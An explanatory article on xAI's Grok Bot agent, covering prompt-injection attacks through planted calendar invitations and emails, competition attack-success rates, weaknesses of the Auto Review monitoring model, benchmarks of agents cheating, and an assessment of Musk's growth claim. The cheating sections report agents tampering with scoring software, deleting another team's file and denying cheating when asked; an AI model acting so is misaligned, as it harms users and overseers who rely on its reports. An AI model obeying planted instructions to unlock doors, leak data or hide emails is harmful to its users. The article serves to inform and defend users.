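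The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. In June it said it had added stronger confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and software to detect planted instructions. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", but the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product.

The same invitations may no longer work on Gemini, and the study didn't test Grok Bot. The study is still relevant because Grok Bot can also read a calendar and control a home.

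A Google Calendar setting reduces the risk. Users can have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. The last option keeps unanswered invitations out of the calendar, but a Bot with access to the mailbox could still read the invitation email.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

The largest test here was a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 by trying to mislead 13 models, including xAI's Grok 4. According to Gray Swan, the 41 scenarios covered email assistants, shopping bots, smart home controllers, and agents that write code or operate a screen.

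Participants wrote text for a place an attacker might control, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

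Agents that used structured tools, much like Grok Bot's connected apps, failed in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen. The two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't prove that connected apps are riskier than computer use.

Participants in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. This made attacks easier, because a real attacker usually has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

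On the other hand, a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. At 8.5% per attempt, the chance is 59% after ten attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which isn't fully true because a model that ignores one message will often ignore a near copy. Even so, a low rate per attempt can still add up to a considerable risk for someone whose Bot reads a lot of mail from strangers.

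Newer models can be much more resistant. The researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed against 45% of them, but Gemini 3 Pro failed against only 16%. Grok 4 was among the more resistant models in this second test, although that is weak evidence about the models xAI uses now.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection in Gray Swan's December 2026 results. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly, with a 94.3% attack success rate over 15 attempts. That figure is presumably the chance that at least one of the 15 attempts works, which would mean about 17% per attempt under the formula above.

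Safeguards outside the model also matter. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked an Anthropic browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. That figure isn't directly comparable with the competition's, and neither comes from a test of Grok Bot.

### What xAI's protections should stop

xAI counts only the user's own messages as requests, so Auto Review shouldn't accept an instruction in an email or web page as permission. Grok Bot also marks each email sent to the Bots' own address as coming from the user or from someone else. xAI says that, by default, a routine that watches this address runs only if the sender passes standard email authentication checks. These checks make it harder for a stranger to pose as a known supplier.

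These protections should stop the attack with the calendar invitation. The user asked only what was on that day, and neither that question nor a later "thanks" justifies unlocking a door. Auto Review should block the action or show an approval card.

Other attacks are harder to catch, as the table shows. It applies xAI's November rules to the kinds of harm that researchers have described.

| What the planted text makes the Bot do | Should Auto Review stop it? | Why it might not |
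|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Yes | It could wrongly accept the action |
| Open a web address that contains private details | Yes | This can look like ordinary browsing |
| Mark an important email as read | Perhaps | This can look like part of sorting the mail |
| Leave an appointment out of a summary | Probably not | The Bot takes no separate action |
| Save a false fact in its memory | No | Auto Review doesn't check changes to memory |

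Nassi and colleagues describe the same risk to memory in Gemini, which keeps saved information from one conversation to the next. Grok Bot users can ask each Bot from time to time what it remembers about them and correct anything they don't recognize.

### Why a second model isn't a complete defense

Auto Review is itself an AI model, and xAI tells companies to use it alongside controls that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as limits on which websites a Bot can reach.

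A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a Bot follows 3% of planted instructions, and Auto Review misses 10% of the resulting harmful actions. About 0.3% of attacks would then succeed. If text that misleads the Bot often misleads Auto Review too, Auto Review might miss half of those actions, and 1.5% of attacks would succeed. These numbers are illustrative, since xAI's page on approvals doesn't give an error rate for Auto Review.

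The competition suggests that models share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the others. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. With small changes, one type of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Auto Review may do better than this because it only has to check whether an action fits the user's request, and it may receive less of the attacker's text. xAI doesn't say how much it receives.

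An unexpected approval card may be the only sign of an attack. xAI advises users not to approve anything whose target or effect they can't identify, and suggests asking the Bot to explain in plain language. But a Bot that has followed a planted instruction may also give a false explanation, so the recipient, web address or device named on the card is better evidence.

After denying the action, the user should delete the suspicious invitation or email by hand. Otherwise, the Bot may read it again the next time they ask about their calendar or mail.

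### How xAI has handled reports about Grok

Two cases involving the Grok chatbot suggest that users shouldn't rely on a quick fix. Neither involved Grok Bot.

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described an attack that used encrypted instructions to make the chatbot leak users' chats and other personal information. xAI had known about the problem since June, but the attack still worked when the article appeared on 20 August, nine days after the Grok Bot beta opened.

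The earlier case dates from December 2024. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a researcher who had spent several weeks answering xAI's questions about prompt injection in Grok. xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a label security teams generally use for issues they don't plan to treat as vulnerabilities.

Two cases aren't enough to predict how xAI would respond to a weakness in Grok Bot, especially since Cursor runs much of the service. But anyone who sees signs of an attack should disconnect the affected account right away and report the problem.

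### When an agent cheats

An agent can also do harm without an outsider's involvement, by taking a shortcut and presenting the job as finished. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models do this across 25 scenarios. Each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

The table shows some of the scores that Gray Swan and Faisal give.

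| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the same figure for Grok 4.7, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse.

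Cheating included tampering with the software that scored the task, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A Bot would make the same kind of mistake if it deleted every overdue reminder to tidy a list.

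The scores are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. But readers can't tell from Grok 4.7's average whether it cheated about half the time in every scenario or almost always in half of them.

Cheating isn't limited to the models at the bottom of the table. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models, none of them from xAI, on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the task's permitted scope. It used an AI monitor to find these actions and warned that the monitor may have missed some.

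### Why Grok 4.7's score doesn't apply directly to Grok Bot

Nobody outside xAI knows which models Grok Bot uses, which is the main reason it would be wrong to conclude that it cheats in half of its jobs. xAI says each request goes either to one of its own models or to another company's. The mix can change at any time, and users can't see in their usage records which model handled a request.

The mix of models could change the average a lot. If half of all requests went to Grok 4.7 and half to a model that scored 4.1%, the average would be 27.5%. If only a tenth went to Grok 4.7, the average would be about 8.8%, and it's possible that none do.

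Gray Swan designed its scenarios to test whether agents would take improper shortcuts. Many phone requests, such as reading out the next appointment, offer little opportunity for one. The risk is higher in long jobs with results that are tedious to check, such as sorting hundreds of emails or comparing a year of invoices.

Auto Review might stop some harmful shortcuts, such as deleting a shared file. It is less likely to catch a Bot that reads ten invoices and claims to have read fifty, because it checks proposed actions, not the truth of the final report.

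Asking "Did you really check them all?" isn't a dependable test either, given how the models in the UK study responded. It is better to ask for evidence the user can check. With the overdue reminders, the user could ask the Bot to list each one it plans to delete and its evidence that the task is done, with links to any emails it relied on. They can open a few of those emails before letting it delete anything.

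## Testing Musk's claim about Grok Bot's growth

On SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October 2026, Musk told analysts that the company was seeing "the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen in my life" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Grok Bot gained paying users quickly that autumn despite the risks. But ChatGPT and Threads, Meta's social network for short posts, gained far more users within days of launching, so his claim can only be true if it excludes free products.

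### What Musk may have been counting

Musk didn't say which measure of growth he meant. On the same call, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, double the number in September. Musk probably meant that kind of growth, but he could have meant several other measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What the company has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
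| Downloads | Installed apps, including those of people who never subscribe | No figure with the claim |
| Active users | People who use Grok Bot in a day or week | About 418,000 a week in mid-September |
| Paying users | Active users with a paid plan | 800,000 a week in early October |
| Revenue | Money from customers | No separate figure for Grok Bot |
| Tasks | Work that Bots do | Users do more each week, but no number |

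Downloads would be the weakest evidence. One subscriber may install the app on a phone, a tablet and a laptop, and someone without a subscription can install it and never get past the payment screen. An app store's chart only ranks an app against its rivals at that moment. Views of Musk's posts on X aren't a count of users, since a view means only that X showed somebody the post.

It also matters whether growth means the percentage increase or the number of users added. A product that goes from 10,000 to 100,000 users grows tenfold but adds only 90,000 people, while one that goes from 10 million to 20 million doubles and adds 10 million.

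Grok Bot started very small. A few people built the prototype in about a month, and the team then introduced it to early users in hundreds of individual sessions, according to *Grok Bot产品负责人万字复盘* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese version of an interview with its product head, Roman Ugarte. If, for example, 500 people were using it just before the launch, reaching 800,000 would be a 1,600-fold increase. Almost any successful product can show a similar increase if the count starts early enough.

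### The user figures so far

| Date in 2026 | Users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Under 100,000 a day | Outside estimate |
| Mid-September | About 418,000 a week | The company |
| 20 September | About 155,000 a day | Outside estimate |
| Early October | 800,000 a week, all paying | The company |
| 26 October | Over 600,000 a day | Outside estimate |

The mid-September figure comes from a company presentation in London. It was 14% higher than a week earlier, according to الإمارات اليوم's *وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف مستخدم* (2026). At that rate, it would take a little over five weeks to double. Grok Bot nearly doubled in about three, or roughly 24% a week, so growth seems to have sped up.

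That calculation assumes both company figures count the same kind of user. The October figure covers only paying users, while the September one may include people on free trials. If it does, the number of paying users grew faster than 24% a week.

The daily figures come from 凤凰网's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026), which attributes them to outside data, including data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website and app traffic. The article says users nearly tripled in less than a month from 20 September, but its own figures show an almost fourfold rise over 36 days. 东方财富网's *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026) gives the same start and end figures, apparently from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

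The estimate of 600,000 daily users is about three weeks newer than the total of 800,000 weekly users, and it may include trial users. By late October the weekly total was probably well above 800,000. The two figures therefore don't show that three quarters of customers use Grok Bot every day.

Two other figures are not reliable measures of Grok Bot's growth. SpaceX told investors that "Grok AI features" had about 117 million monthly users on 31 March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026), but Grok Bot didn't launch until August. SpaceXSI (2026) wrote in September that its support team was receiving 175% more requests. That team had just merged with the one at Cursor, which joined the company on 14 August, so part of the increase may have come from Cursor's customers.

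### How access became cheaper

Some of the growth must have come from giving more people access. KNTS reported in *Grok Bot brings always-on AI agents to your Mac and iPhone* that the cheapest eligible plan cost $120 a month at launch.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Grok Bot | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy subscribers | $300 |
| 11 August | Cursor Ultra subscribers | $200 |
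| 11 August | Cursor Teams Premium subscribers | $120 per person |
| By 22 August | Subscribers to more SuperGrok and Cursor plans | Varied |
| From 12 October | New customers on X's Premium, Super or Ultra plan | $30, $100 or $200 |

Shubham (2026), in *Grok Bot is here for more subscribers*, reported the August change, and 凤凰网 gives the October prices. An individual who needed a $200 plan on launch day could therefore use Grok Bot on a $30 plan two months later. By 11 November, xAI's list of eligible plans also included the older Cursor plans and linked Grok and X subscriptions.

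凤凰网 reports that daily users rose for 16 days in a row, the longest run since the launch. If the run ended on 26 October, it began around 11 October, almost exactly when the new plans went on sale. Phone app access arrived near the end of the run. The daily totals don't show how many people came for the new functions and how many came because they could now afford the product.

### Why sign-ups can rise without lasting use

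Many people got Grok Bot with a subscription they already had. Suppose xAI opens it to a million existing subscribers and one in ten tries it that week. The number of paid weekly users would rise by 100,000, although nobody paid extra. If three quarters of them never came back, only 25,000 would remain a few weeks later. SpaceX hasn't said how many of the 800,000 subscribed in order to use Grok Bot.

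Free offers have a similar effect. According to xAI's November documentation, people could get a trial with free usage credit on the web or desktop, and Apple's App Store had separate introductory trials. Users could also get their weekly usage limit reset by referring a friend, which gives heavy users a reason to recruit others. Trial users shouldn't appear in a count of paying users, but someone who forgets to cancel an App Store trial becomes a paying user.

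Musk can also advertise the product at almost no cost. SpaceX owns X and sells Grok Bot through X's subscriptions, and Musk's posts there reach a huge audience. This can bring in curious people quickly, but it doesn't keep them using the product.

A growth rate on its own can't show how many people leave. Suppose a product has 400,000 weekly users and grows by 14% to 456,000:

- If 2% of the old users leave that week, it needs 64,000 new ones.
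- If 20% leave, it needs 136,000 new ones.

Both products would report the same growth, but the second would start shrinking soon after it ran out of new people to attract.

There is some evidence of lasting interest. Musk told analysts that people were using Grok Bot "more per week", and Shotwell called businesses the fastest-growing group of customers. Companies that build a product into their sales or IT work are less likely to drop it after a week. However, neither executive said how many users stayed, and average use can rise simply because the least interested people have left.

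### Growth that cost more than it earned

Grok Bot may also have grown quickly because it was too cheap. On 1 November, a user whose weekly allowance had run out four days early asked Musk for a reset. Musk replied that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue", Osmonbekov reported. When users pay a fixed monthly price, a heavy user can cost the company much more than a light one.

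By then, xAI had cut the usage included in its plans, and some subscribers were complaining, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). People who joined for a generous allowance may leave when it shrinks. The user figures above all predate the complaints, so they can't show whether that happened.

SpaceX's revenue neither confirms nor refutes Musk's claim about Grok Bot's growth. The company's AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, about nine times as much as a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, says this revenue nearly tripled, presumably compared with the previous quarter. Much of the increase came from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, and the purchase of Cursor added more.

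Grok Bot's share was probably small. Even if 800,000 people had each paid $200 a month for the whole quarter, the total would be $480 million, about 6% of the division's revenue. At $30 a month, it would be $72 million, or 1%. Grok Bot probably brought in closer to $72 million, or less, because it was on sale for only about seven weeks of the quarter and had fewer than 800,000 users for most of that time.

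### How ChatGPT and Threads grew

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a million users five days later. Threads launched in July 2023 and passed 100 million sign-ups in its first five days, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Grok Bot had about 418,000 weekly users after five weeks.

Similarweb has estimated daily use for all three products, which allows a closer comparison. The ChatGPT figure appeared in a widely reported analysis by the bank UBS.

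| Product | Date of estimate | Time since launch | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 7 July 2023 | 2 days | About 49 million, on Android alone |
| ChatGPT | January 2023 | 1 to 2 months | About 13 million |
| Grok Bot | 26 October 2026 | 11 weeks | Over 600,000 |

At an earlier stage, ChatGPT had more than 20 times as many daily users as Grok Bot. The estimates aren't perfectly comparable, because ChatGPT's counts website visitors, but no plausible error would explain a difference that large.

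Musk's claim also fails against these two when growth is measured as a percentage. Like Grok Bot, both started from almost nothing, but they passed a million users within five days. Grok Bot still had fewer than a million paid weekly users after eight weeks.

Threads also shows why early totals can mislead. Similarweb's estimate of the app's daily Android users fell to about 24 million within a week of the peak, while total sign-ups kept rising.

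Meta's AI product Muse, a more recent rival, also grew faster than Grok Bot. It launched on 8 September 2026, and Zuckerberg told analysts in October that it had attracted 10 million users. That is more than 20 times Grok Bot's weekly user total at a similar age, though Meta's figure may include everyone who ever tried Muse.

Even one of Musk's own products added more people than Grok Bot. According to SpaceX's filing, monthly users of the Grok AI features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later. The increase was only 31%, but it amounted to 28 million people, 35 times Grok Bot's paid weekly users in October.

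### The best case for the claim

Unlike Grok Bot, ChatGPT and Threads were free. Far fewer people will pay $30 a month for a product than will try a free one, so a fair test would compare Grok Bot with other paid products. By that standard, 800,000 paying weekly users in about eight weeks is impressive, especially for a beta that at first came only with expensive plans. The number also doubled in a month, after the launch publicity had passed.

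ChatGPT Plus, the $20 subscription that OpenAI introduced in February 2023, would be a natural comparison. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published subscriber numbers for the plan's first two months, so nobody outside the company can say whether ChatGPT Plus or Grok Bot grew faster.

Musk was also describing personal experience. Many of the products he has worked on, such as cars, rockets and satellite internet, need factories or launches before they can reach more customers, so a software subscription can easily outgrow them in percentage terms. The claim may well be true in this narrow sense, but it is much weaker than "the fastest-growing product ever", which readers could easily take it to mean.

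### Which figures would settle it

SpaceX could make the claim testable by publishing four things:

1. The number of paying users in each week since 11 August, with one definition throughout.
2. How many of them bought a plan after Grok Bot became part of it, and how many already had one.
3. The share of each month's new users who were still active 12 weeks later.
4. Revenue from Grok Bot alone, after refunds and without the value of bundled products.

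The first figure would allow a comparison that doesn't depend on where the count starts, such as how many days Grok Bot and other subscriptions each took to go from 100,000 to 800,000 paying users. A single paid product that did so in less time would refute the claim that Grok Bot's growth was the fastest among paid products. Confirming the claim would require comparing SpaceX's figures with those of every serious candidate, including products whose owners have never published theirs, and finding that Grok Bot grew faster than all of them.

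The third figure would show whether the growth lasted. People who joined in the week of 12 October, when the $30 plan arrived, will reach 12 weeks in early January 2027. If most of them are still using Grok Bot then, despite the smaller allowances, the lower price does not fully explain the October growth.
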